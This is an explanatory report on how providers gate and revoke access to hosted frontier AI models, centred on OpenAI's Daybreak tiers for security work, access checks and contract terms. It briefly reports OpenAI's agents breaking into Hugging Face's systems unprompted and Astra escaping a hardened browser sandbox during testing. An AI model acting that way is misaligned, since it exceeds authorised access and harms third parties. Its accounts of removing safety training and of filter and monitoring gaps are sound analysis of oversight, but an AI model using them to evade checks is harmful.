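# Permissioned and Revocable Access to Frontier AI Models

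## How providers control who uses a hosted model

Permissioned access to an AI model means that the company running the model decides who may use it and for what, and can end that permission later. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sell access to their strongest systems this way. Both are providers, companies that develop models and run them for others. A hosted model runs on computers that the provider or a cloud partner controls. Customers send it requests over the internet and receive answers, but never hold a copy of the model. Most customers get permission by opening an account and paying. For certain models and uses, including computer security, providers vet the customer first, and the resulting permission is called trusted access.

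A provider can use these powers to deny dangerous help to people who would misuse it. It can also use them against a competitor or by mistake, and a business that has built its product on a hosted model it doesn't own then loses access to that model.

### Hosted models and published weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model without the provider. Some developers publish their weights for download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases, one hosted and one with published weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same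 with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights, and people were downloading them more than 3 million times a month at the time of the comparison. A developer can stop distributing a model's weights, which makes the model harder to find, but existing copies still work.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can still do after release: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The host can do none of these to a copy that someone has downloaded. Whoever runs the copy can leave out the external filters that screen requests and answers, and can undo the model's safety training with little more difficulty. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with published weights, for less than $200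 of computing. Some providers let customers retrain a hosted model without giving them its weights, and researchers have stripped protections that way too, but the provider can notice the attack and close the account.

Many forms of release fall between a model that never leaves its developer and one that anybody can download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public, because it treats everything after that point as irreversible. Developers can embed watermarks or fingerprints that help trace modified copies to their source, though tracing a copy does not let them recall it. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), these signals are harder to sustain in published models than in hosted ones.

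Nobody can revoke model weights that a customer has already downloaded, which helps anyone worried about losing access. Toh and Jain, who oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models, acknowledge that published weights allow private use on one's own machines, independent auditing and less dependence on a few companies. Published models also limit what a provider can achieve by revoking access to a hosted one. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best published models trail the best hosted ones by 6 to 12 months. If that holds, cutting off a dangerous user delays them by roughly that long, and a customer cut off without good reason is set back by about as much.

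### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, gave the idea its name. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which limits harmful uses and stops the user from getting round those limits by altering or rebuilding the system. OpenAI had already tried two kinds of restricted release. In 2019 it first published only smaller versions of GPT-2, fearing that the model would be used to write convincing fake news, but recipients had full copies of whatever it published. In 2020 it kept GPT-3 on its own servers, approved users individually, and sorted their purposes into generally safe ones, forbidden ones such as spam, and ones to be judged case by case.

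Shevlane's argument is based on software being both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. If a tool has both good and bad uses, withholding part of the information works badly, because users end up knowing either too little to run it or enough to do anything with it. For example, Microsoft researchers released DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Hosting lets people use the tool while the provider keeps the information, so the provider can allow some uses without giving users full control.

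One objection to hosting is that it concentrates power in the companies that own the models, which also have a commercial interest in whom they serve. Shevlane responds that governments or independent bodies could set the rules on access, and that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it. The second point is a fair correction to the habit of calling open release "democratic". The first depends on somebody building those outside institutions, and until then the companies still decide who gets access.

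### The path of one request

Suppose a firm sells a coding assistant that runs on an OpenAI model. Its software sends requests to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program communicate with another. The firm has an organisation on OpenAI's platform, which its staff join with their own accounts. According to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, an organisation contains projects, and each project has its own members, secret keys and list of models it may use. The firm can restrict a key to certain functions. It can also give a key to a "service account", which represents a piece of software rather than an employee. OpenAI can use the key sent with each request to identify the organisation and project, but not the person typing.

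A request can fail before the model generates any text. The table combines the reasons for failure in OpenAI's *Error codes* with the check for permission to use the model.

| What OpenAI checks | Ground for refusal | Who controls the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Revoked, deleted, from another project, or without the needed permission | Mainly the customer |
| Membership | The sender belongs to no organisation | Mainly the customer |
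| Network address | Outside the customer's list of allowed addresses | The customer |
| Country | OpenAI does not serve it | OpenAI |
| Pace | Too many requests in a short time | OpenAI, and the customer for single projects |
| Money | No prepaid credit, or spending above the customer's own cap | The customer |
| Monthly usage | Above the ceiling OpenAI assigned | OpenAI |
| Model | No approval for this organisation and project | OpenAI approves, the customer's administrator switches it on |

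Half of these refusals come from the customer's own settings, so a blocked request is weak evidence that a provider has shut anyone out.

The check on the model matters most for trusted access. A user who knows a restricted model's name still needs approval to use it. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval is specific to the person or service, the organisation and project, the model, and the product. In Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work, an administrator must also enable the project and then the model. OpenAI tells customers to renew the key after that.

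System-level safeguards are filters outside the model that screen its inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes software that sorts requests by risk. If a user looks suspicious, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs further checks, and if those fail, the user receives nothing. The model can also refuse a request itself because it has been trained to do so. These model-level refusals remain even when the provider turns off the outside filters for a trusted customer.

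If the request passes, the provider sends the answer to the firm and keeps a record. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, these logs may contain the prompt, the answer and the filters' results, though approved customers can have their content left out, with exceptions. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts and answers after processing. They face an extra check, probably because OpenAI has less to review afterwards. OpenAI may block individual security requests from them that look suspicious, sometimes partway through an answer.

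An organisation whose requests repeatedly trigger high risk levels gets errors and a warning email. If such requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the whole organisation's access to the model. One malicious user of the coding assistant could therefore cause all the others to lose access. To avoid this, the firm can attach a "safety identifier" to each request, which is a stable label for the end user, scrambled so that it does not reveal a name or email address. OpenAI can then block only that label.

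In security cases, the loss of access is temporary, and a customer who thinks it is a mistake can ask OpenAI's support staff to restore access before seven days are up. But if OpenAI blocks a label outright, which at present can happen over suspicious biology or chemistry, it has no way to unblock it. OpenAI warns that its security filters will occasionally catch legitimate research. It expects the filters to affect a small portion of traffic but gives no figure.

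### Four controls and three parties

Most disputes over access concern one of four controls. Identity settles who the customer is. Scope settles which models that customer may use and for what. Records show what the customer did. The last control is revocation, by which the provider ends one customer's permission, for a time or for good. (Taking a model away from all its users at once is a different act, withdrawal, and it needs no finding against any of them.)

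These controls depend on each other. A ban does little if the banned person can open a second account, so OpenAI asks its customers to prevent this. Records help only if they can be traced to a person, and providers often know little about the end users. For users who have not logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows a session ID in place of a hashed username. At the other extreme, a provider can run a know-your-customer check, borrowed from banking, by examining identity documents or company records.

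Four controls are already in commercial use: account identity, access permissions, output filters, and procedures for slowing, suspending or ending a customer's access. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon's cloud business and rated twenty ways of governing a model while it runs. Fifteen, including these four, use technology that at least one major provider has in production. Account identity here means less than a full know-your-customer check, although Anthropic does collect identity documents and biometric data in defined circumstances.

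How well the controls work depends on who is trying to get around them. Ansari judged thirteen of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a user with a state's resources. These are one researcher's judgements, based on documents. A second rater checked only the readiness ratings of seven mechanisms, and nobody tested the systems by attacking them. The pattern is still plausible, because providers built these tools to stop casual misuse.

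The provider can use these controls to shut a customer out, and so can a cloud company that resells the model, as Amazon and Google both do with Claude. A reseller has its own accounts, quotas and logs, and may add its own filters. Google, for example, screens images sent to Anthropic's models for suspected child abuse material, separately from Anthropic's filtering. A customer who buys through a reseller therefore needs the continuing consent of two companies, but one who loses an account with Amazon or Google can in principle buy the same model from the other or directly from Anthropic.

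A government doesn't handle requests to a hosted model, so it must act through the companies that do. It can forbid them to serve certain customers or countries, or order them to stop serving a model entirely, as the United States did in June 2026 with an order that took two models offline worldwide. Customers can't get around an order of that kind by switching to another seller of the same model. They also have to object elsewhere, because a provider's support desk can reverse the provider's own mistakes but can't lift a government order.

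### What a verified identity leaves open, and what revocation leaves behind

A passport check establishes who somebody is, but reveals very little about what that person wants. This matters most for dual-use work, which serves both protection and attack. A tester hired by a hospital to break into its network and a criminal planning to extort the hospital may send identical requests, and both may have genuine papers. OpenAI therefore weighs identity together with risk and intended use when it considers an application to Daybreak. However, stated intentions are hard to check and can change after approval. Approval also does not determine which systems the customer may access. OpenAI leaves that to the customer, and advises comparing each sensitive action with the agreed scope of the job before the software carries it out. An identity check does provide somebody to hold responsible afterwards,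 which may deter an established company but will do little to deter a person using stolen papers.

Revoking access only prevents future use. Shevlane observed, about software, that someone who shares information cannot later take it back, and the same is true of a model's answers. If a customer has already received working code for an attack, closing the account blocks further requests, but the customer keeps the code. Even a filter that stops an answer halfway cannot take back the half already sent. To prevent a single very harmful answer, a provider has to refuse before sending anything, which means judging the request on little evidence and sometimes turning away honest users.

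A customer can also collect enough of a model's answers to train another model, a practice known as distillation. Shevlane suggested request quotas as a defence, and these slow the collection. If the provider notices only after the training is done, closing the customer's account won't stop the new model, which is already running on somebody else's computers.

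## OpenAI's Daybreak: verified identity and tiers of access for security work

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security work, on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, which it then considered its most capable model for such work. Security work is dual-use, so OpenAI's safeguards against hackers were also hindering people who protect systems. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code". OpenAI decided to consider who sent a request as well as its content. Individuals who proved their identity would run into fewer blocks, and some security teams could ask to join an invitation-only scheme with more permissive models.

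### From a pilot to two tiers

In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. It could also examine compiled software for flaws without the source code. At first, only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers could use it. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it wanted to "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use" and to rely on clear, objective criteria that it could increasingly automate.

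The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the procedure did not fully match this aim. Anyone could start the basic identity check by photographing a government document, but the best tools still required a separate application through a Google form. OpenAI kept that division with its next security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*, OpenAI intended the model for a smaller group of "highly verified" defenders. In June, OpenAI was telling customers that approval for the programme did not automatically include access to this model.

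OpenAI named the two tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red on 10 August, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). They roughly follow the split in security exercises, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it. Daybreak Blue gives approved customers OpenAI's general models with fewer blocks on defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security and covers work that looks like an attack, such as building a working exploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous. The first new model in Red was GPT-5.6-Cyber, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model that OpenAI had first released to a limited list of customers.

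### The delay of Astra

Three days before announcing the tiers, OpenAI had said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a general model it was still developing. The term comes from its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

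- The model can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-protected real systems without human help.
- The model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra's Critical rating, the first OpenAI had given any model. In expert-led tests, Astra had escaped a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer.

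OpenAI worried about malicious users and about the model attacking something without being asked. During a recent security test, its own AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen the surrounding controls, and delayed larger training runs for future versions until late August. It also trained Astra to refuse more firmly. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try many wordings and needs only one to work, so OpenAI still relies on outside filters and on watching accounts.

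OpenAI then released the model, as GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations, and over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and API customers. The release excluded advanced security work, which OpenAI planned to open first to a small group of testers and later to Daybreak Blue customers. OpenAI warned that the new monitoring would sometimes interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including long ones with no obvious connection to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the suspicious step and continue, but a task sent through the API stops.

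OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, which hardly ever refuses, in the same week that it was holding Astra back. The Next Web attributes the different treatment to the framework, which measures a model's capability and not who receives it. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber at High, one level below Astra, so it could release the model. This makes sense if capability limits the worst damage a model can do. It also means that the safety of GPT-5.6-Cyber depends heavily on customer vetting, which the capability rating doesn't assess.

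Outside tests give some idea of what the vetting protects. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a well-defended simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that testers had disabled the models' security safeguards. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

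A setup error in these tests gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no passwords. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said it provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Irregular's earlier evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Even with these limits, an attacker with an unfiltered Astra could seriously harm an ordinary company for a few hundred dollars.

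### Which models each tier opens

The effect of approval for a tier depends on the model. OpenAI calls the benefit "reduced refusals", meaning fewer blocks on security work. The table shows how approval affected each model at the end of November 2026, according to OpenAI.

| Model | No Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier general models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
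| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for existing approved customers only |
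| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval for this model |

In September OpenAI said that advanced security work on Astra would reach Blue customers after the testers, but by late November only Blue users whose organisation also had Red approval could do it. A hospital's security team with only Blue approval can use Astra, but with the same safeguards as any other customer. To get fewer refusals, it has to go back to GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna or an older model.

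OpenAI has added another level of approval within Red, the top tier. Every organisation in Red may use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber is initially open only to those that OpenAI has approved for that model. OpenAI will remove the older GPT-5.5-Cyber from the API on 1 February 2027.

### What happens when the filters come off

To test how much difference the tiers make, OpenAI gave models requests for advanced cybersecurity work, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting past a login, and counted how often they responded. It calls this measure the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate.

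| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI described Blue as removing the system-level safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised the share of these requests it answered by half a percentage point. The model was declining them because of its training. The larger changes came from models that OpenAI had trained differently. For example, OpenAI asked for a program that bypasses the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber began to explain how. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, and so did GPT-5.6 Sol, both with and without the system-level safeguards. A professional tester might want this program to demonstrate a weakness, but a thief could use it to take over somebody's accounts.

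The test is weak evidence about the everyday defensive work that Blue is for, because OpenAI picked difficult requests that its ordinary models learn to refuse. Filters may be the main obstacle in everyday work, so Blue may help more there than it did in the test. OpenAI also ran the test internally on a product it sells, and the announcement doesn't give the number of requests. A request counted as completed if the model answered it, whether or not the answer worked.

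Other results in the same announcement suggest that the security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, refuses much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol but isn't always more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known flaws into working exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did best on a harder exploit-building test with the standard limit on steps, and it also scored higher at finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI thinks the security model's reports were sometimes too short. Much of what Red adds over Blue is therefore a model that refuses less. If a filter misses a dangerous request from an ordinary customer, the model is still trained to refuse it. OpenAI has deliberately weakened that training for Red customers, so the vetting has to make up for it.

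OpenAI tells approved customers that Daybreak can reduce certain system-level refusals, but that model-level refusals and usage rules may still apply. This promises less than the August description of Blue and is probably safer for customers to plan around.

### How an individual gets in

An individual can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires a paid plan and a secured account before it will check the applicant's identity.

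**Account security.** The applicant turns on Advanced Account Security and registers at least two secure sign-in methods. The setting disables passwords, codes sent by email or text message, and the usual account recovery by email. OpenAI signs the applicant out of every device and supplies recovery keys. Anyone who loses every sign-in method and all the recovery keys may lose the account permanently, and support staff can't bypass the setting.

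At least one of the sign-in methods must be a **physical key**, a small hardware device that follows FIDO2, a standard for signing in without a password. The device holds a secret number called the private key, and OpenAI holds a matching public key. At each sign-in, OpenAI sends a fresh challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and OpenAI checks the signature with the public key. The private key never crosses the internet. The signature also covers the website's address, so OpenAI will reject one made on a fake login page.

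Many phones and password managers offer the same kind of credential, known as a passkey, but OpenAI doesn't accept those for this purpose. These services can often copy a passkey to the owner's other devices, so anyone who breaks into the account used for copying may get the passkey too. OpenAI therefore requires a non-exportable key, one that can't leave the hardware, so a thief needs the device itself. This also makes it harder for an approved user to share the account widely, because the device has to be physically handed over. When the applicant registers the device, it sends signed information about its model, which OpenAI verifies. Some certified products still fail, and OpenAI names two, the TrustKey T110 and T120.

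The physical key protects the sign-in, but malicious software on the user's computer could still misuse a session that is already open.

Persona, an outside verification company, runs the identity check. It includes a government document, a know-your-customer check and other signals such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The applicant then selects which registered hardware key to use for Daybreak. The identity check connects a real person to the account, and the key is meant to keep that person in control of it.

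Passing all these steps doesn't guarantee admission. When reviewing applications, OpenAI considers risk, intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That ability seems hard for a stranger to measure objectively, and hard for an unknown early-career researcher to prove.

OpenAI has given two dates for the hardware requirement. In August, it announced that all individual accounts were to start using the keys from 1 September 2026. In later help pages, it told existing users to comply by 1 October to keep their access. Biometric Update had reported that the September date applied to existing members too, so OpenAI seems to have given them an extra month, though it didn't explain the change.

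### How an organisation gets in

A company fills in an intake form, and Persona then emails the contact named on it to carry out a know-your-business check, the corporate version of the identity check. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. OpenAI then reviews whether the company is eligible and suitable, and decides on Blue and Red separately. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the customer handles most of the steps after approval. The company must choose the users and projects that need access, switch Daybreak on for them, and name someone to run the first piece of work and someone to review it.

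OpenAI checks the company more closely than its employees. An employee may never show Persona a passport, and the rule about physical keys applies to the individual route. For Red, OpenAI requires single sign-on, so staff sign in through their employer's login system. The employer can then remove access when someone leaves, and OpenAI relies on the employer's judgment in hiring. This is reasonable, since an employer knows its staff better than OpenAI does and has more to lose than an anonymous account holder. But the people with access to the most permissive models may have faced fewer personal checks by OpenAI than a freelancer with Blue.

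Both routes allow internal use only. A company can't build Daybreak into a product for its customers unless it joins a separate partner programme. The partners include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. A company that buys OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud business still needs OpenAI's approval for Daybreak. OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees access.

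### One request to GPT-6 Cyber

Suppose a bank has completed this process and its security team wants to know whether a newly published flaw endangers one of its servers. The team writes a program that asks GPT-6 Cyber to build a harmless demonstration of the flaw. Eight conditions must hold before the request reaches the model.

| Gate | Who controls it | What the bank notices if it fails |
|---|---|---|
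| Red approval | OpenAI | The project settings have no switch for Daybreak Red |
| Approval for GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber works but GPT-6 Cyber doesn't |
| A project other than the default one | The bank | The default project offers no Daybreak switch |
| The Red switch | An owner of the bank's API organisation | The switch is visible but off, and the request fails |
| A key from that project | The bank's developers | The request fails although the project's settings are right |
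| The field `access_programs.cyber`, set to `daybreak_red` | The bank's program | The request fails |
| An approved network address | The bank and OpenAI | The request works from one server and fails from another |
| Private Safety Processing, if the project has zero data retention | The bank and OpenAI | The request fails in that project |

OpenAI has to approve the bank for Red and then for the model. Turning on the Red switch doesn't grant either approval. The bank also needs a separate project because OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak in the default one. The separate project helps keep security work apart from the software that serves the bank's customers.

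Next, an owner of the bank's whole API organisation has to turn on the Red switch, because the project's manager can't. The change can take about 15 minutes, so a failure in the first few minutes doesn't mean the setup is wrong. The program must then use this project's secret key.

The field `access_programs.cyber` specifies which level of access a request is meant to use. It doesn't select a model, so the request must also name GPT-6 Cyber to use that model. Mistakes in this field are harder to spot with a general model. If a Red customer leaves the field out of a request to GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies standard safeguards and may still return an ordinary answer. The customer could easily blame the model for a refusal caused by the missing field.

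By default, OpenAI also requires the bank to list the network addresses from which it will call GPT-6 Cyber, so a stolen key won't work from the thief's own computer. Projects with zero data retention generally also need Private Safety Processing, a separate safety arrangement.

The symptoms in the table are partly deduced from how the gates work. For most failed requests, OpenAI gives customers a checklist and asks them to send support the exact error and request ID. If GPT-5.6-Cyber works and GPT-6 Cyber doesn't, the cause might be a missing model approval, the network address or the safety arrangement. OpenAI's list of available models can't confirm which, because it omits some models that a customer can use.

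Even when all eight gates are open, a request can still fail because of its content. A filter may return an error called `cyber_policy` or send the request to another model. The model may also reply with a refusal. OpenAI suggests trying an authorised test on a local machine, using a flaw in the web software React. The flaw became public in December 2025. In a successful run, the model builds a demonstration that works on the vulnerable version and fails on the repaired one. If the model refuses, it might offer to write a tool that only checks for the flaw. OpenAI warns that such a refusal doesn't by itself mean that access is missing.

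Most of these gates protect against a leaked key, a careless setting or a customer-facing product with the wrong permissions. None of them checks that the server in the request belongs to the bank.

### Who cannot enter

OpenAI rejects anyone whose identity check shows they are under 18. It also can't approve people in regions where it doesn't offer Daybreak, whatever their credentials. Employees can't qualify as individuals on enterprise-managed work accounts because Advanced Account Security isn't available on those accounts, so they need their employer to apply.

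The largest gap is for people who work alone. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. By November it was accepting only businesses for Red. Some individuals had access as an exception, but OpenAI had no application for others to request one. A freelance tester whom companies hire to break into their systems does the work Red is meant for, but can apply only for Blue. Blue applies standard safeguards to the GPT-6.2 models, so on those models the tester gets no more help with security work than an ordinary paying user.

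OpenAI may have a good reason for this. A company has records OpenAI can inspect, an administrator it can call and a reputation to protect, and AISI's results make it easy to see why OpenAI would want all three. But independent researchers also find flaws that companies miss, and OpenAI had written in April that it wanted to serve legitimate defenders "large and small".

The system sometimes lets an applicant who fails the identity check try again. If that attempt fails too, OpenAI's support staff can't override the result or reveal which checks led to it, so an honest applicant may never learn whether the cause was a bad photograph or a judgement about them.

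## The contract a trusted customer signs, and how approval is lost

A company that applies to OpenAI's security programme accepts extra contract terms on the application form. OpenAI calls them the Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum, after the programme's original name. The addendum's six clauses become part of the company's existing agreement with OpenAI, which may be the standard agreement, a negotiated enterprise contract, or the version for customers who buy through Amazon's cloud.

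These were the terms on 9 August 2026, the day before OpenAI announced the Blue and Red tiers. By late November OpenAI had renamed the form *Request Daybreak Access*, so new applicants should check whether the clauses have changed too. OpenAI's November help pages still contain the main restrictions.

### What the customer promises

In the first clause, the company guarantees that its answers on the form are "true and correct in all respects" and agrees to tell OpenAI if they change. This protects OpenAI against applicants who lie and approved companies whose business later changes. The employee who signs promises only that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after careful inquiry. If an answer is wrong, the company has broken its guarantee even if the employee could not have known.

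The clause is unclear about whether the company must report small changes. One sentence requires it to report "material" changes, but the next treats failure to report any change as a material breach, a violation that can end a contract. A cautious company will report every change, even a new contact person.

The second clause restricts use to legitimate, defensive and authorised security work by the company's own personnel. It excludes anything that "may cause harm, disruption, or unauthorized access". OpenAI is guarding against a vetted customer who attacks someone, but the wording is awkward for professional testers, because even an authorised test can crash a live server.

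The third clause bans "cyber abuse", which covers acts such as stealing passwords and knocking services offline. It allows malware analysis, authorised testing and similar work, provided it doesn't enable real harm or give attackers usable help. In November, OpenAI defined abuse more by permission, counting dual-use work as abuse if the customer acted maliciously, without authorisation or beyond the authorisation granted. If a hospital hires a firm to test its booking system and the tester follows a flaw into the server that holds patient records, that could be abuse under the November wording, even if the tester only wanted to help. The customer has to get the permission in writing and keep the work within it. It seems right to put this burden on the customer, since OpenAI can't know what the hospital agreed to.

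The fourth clause covers the organisation ID, secret keys and user accounts that OpenAI has approved. Only personnel who need access may have it, and the company may not pass the credentials to outsiders. It also may not share or sell the model's capabilities without OpenAI's written consent. Without these limits, one approved company could give access to others that OpenAI had never checked. A security consultancy can use the model to test a client's network with the client's permission, but it can't let the client use the model. The addendum doesn't define "personnel", so it is unclear whether the term includes a freelancer working on the company's account. This matters to freelance testers, who can't apply for Red themselves.

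The same clause requires the company to tell OpenAI immediately if it reasonably suspects misuse, including by its own staff. The company may well notice first, because it knows what its employees are supposed to be doing. But OpenAI doesn't promise leniency to a customer that reports itself, and the report could lead to a suspension. A customer therefore has some reason to keep quiet about a minor incident, although doing so is also a breach.

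### Suspension without refund, and liability without a cap

Under the fifth clause, OpenAI may take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services or its business. It can ask for more documents, impose new conditions, or suspend or end access without a refund. This lets OpenAI act within minutes if an approved account starts attacking someone. But protecting OpenAI's "business" is a much broader purpose than safety. The clause doesn't mention notice, reasons or appeal, and the customer bears any losses from a mistaken suspension.

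OpenAI's standard agreement is more generous. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to notify a customer before suspending it, to limit the suspension to what a security emergency requires, and to restore access promptly once the customer has fixed the problem. The addendum doesn't expressly cancel these promises, so a suspended customer could argue they still apply. OpenAI could answer that "sole discretion" overrides them. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, a revised standard agreement took effect in January 2026, so the wording may have changed.

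The sixth clause is an indemnity, a promise to cover somebody else's losses. If anyone uses the approved credentials in violation of the addendum and a third party wins money from OpenAI over it, the customer must cover that money and OpenAI's legal fees. If a thief steals a firm's key and attacks a hospital with it, and the hospital sues OpenAI and wins, the firm has to pay, because it is responsible for everything that happens under its credentials and the clause makes no exception for theft.

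The May 2025 agreement generally caps each side's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, though indemnities were already exempt. The last sentence of the sixth clause makes a larger change by removing the limits on the customer's liability, but not OpenAI's, for the whole addendum. A false answer on the form could therefore cost a company more than a year's fees, even if no third party sues.

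The case for this is that an attack can cause losses far larger than the fee for the model, and the customer is in the best position to guard its keys. But a bank can absorb or insure that risk much more easily than a five-person security firm, which may be doing equally useful work.

### Stricter uses for government work

OpenAI sets further terms for customers it approves for government work. They may use the models only for authorised defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government's own systems, or infrastructure that a government has confirmed as protected. They may not use the models for offensive operations, general corporate security or commercial product development. Under this approval, a defence contractor could use the models to protect a ministry's network but not the contractor's own payroll system.

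Government bodies get easier financial terms. If the law forbids a government body from accepting the indemnity in the sixth clause, that clause doesn't apply, and OpenAI has to bear the risk itself. In the terms for US federal buyers that the General Services Administration approved in April, OpenAI (2026) also promises a proportional refund if it discontinues a service the buyer has contracted for. This refund covers discontinued products, not suspended customers, but it shows that "without refund" is a commercial choice.

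### How an individual loses approval

Individuals with Daybreak Blue probably lose approval most often through routine account changes. OpenAI can withdraw approval if the person moves to a plan that doesn't qualify, switches off Advanced Account Security, or no longer has a qualifying hardware key registered. The person keeps their ChatGPT account and existing chats. Losing a key or starting account recovery, which involves a 48-hour wait, doesn't in itself end approval.

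Fixing the problem doesn't restore approval automatically. The notice of revocation names the requirement that changed. The user fixes the problem, repeats the identity check if the cause was account security, and applies again. OpenAI then reviews the application and may reject it. This is severe for someone who only let a subscription lapse, since OpenAI had already judged that person suitable. A new check makes more sense after a change in account security, because somebody else may have taken over the account.

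OpenAI can also revoke approval on policy grounds, in which case it tells users to follow the instructions in their notice. As with a first application, its support staff can't override or explain a failed verification. This secrecy makes the checks harder to cheat, but users also have more trouble contesting a wrong decision.

OpenAI removed some Blue users' access when it corrected a technical fault in its verification process. It told them, "This was our error, and we're sorry for the disruption." It then asked them to verify again and reapply under the current eligibility rules, with no guarantee of getting access back. OpenAI doesn't say what went wrong or how many people it affected.

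If the fault had let people through without a proper check, OpenAI had good reason to check them again. But it could have left their access on for a week or two during the recheck. In OpenAI's own test, Blue barely changed how many advanced attack requests GPT-5.6 Sol answered, so a short grace period would probably have added little risk. Instead, users lost access because of OpenAI's mistake, and a user who had qualified under older rules might not qualify again.

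### What Anthropic and Google promise a suspended customer

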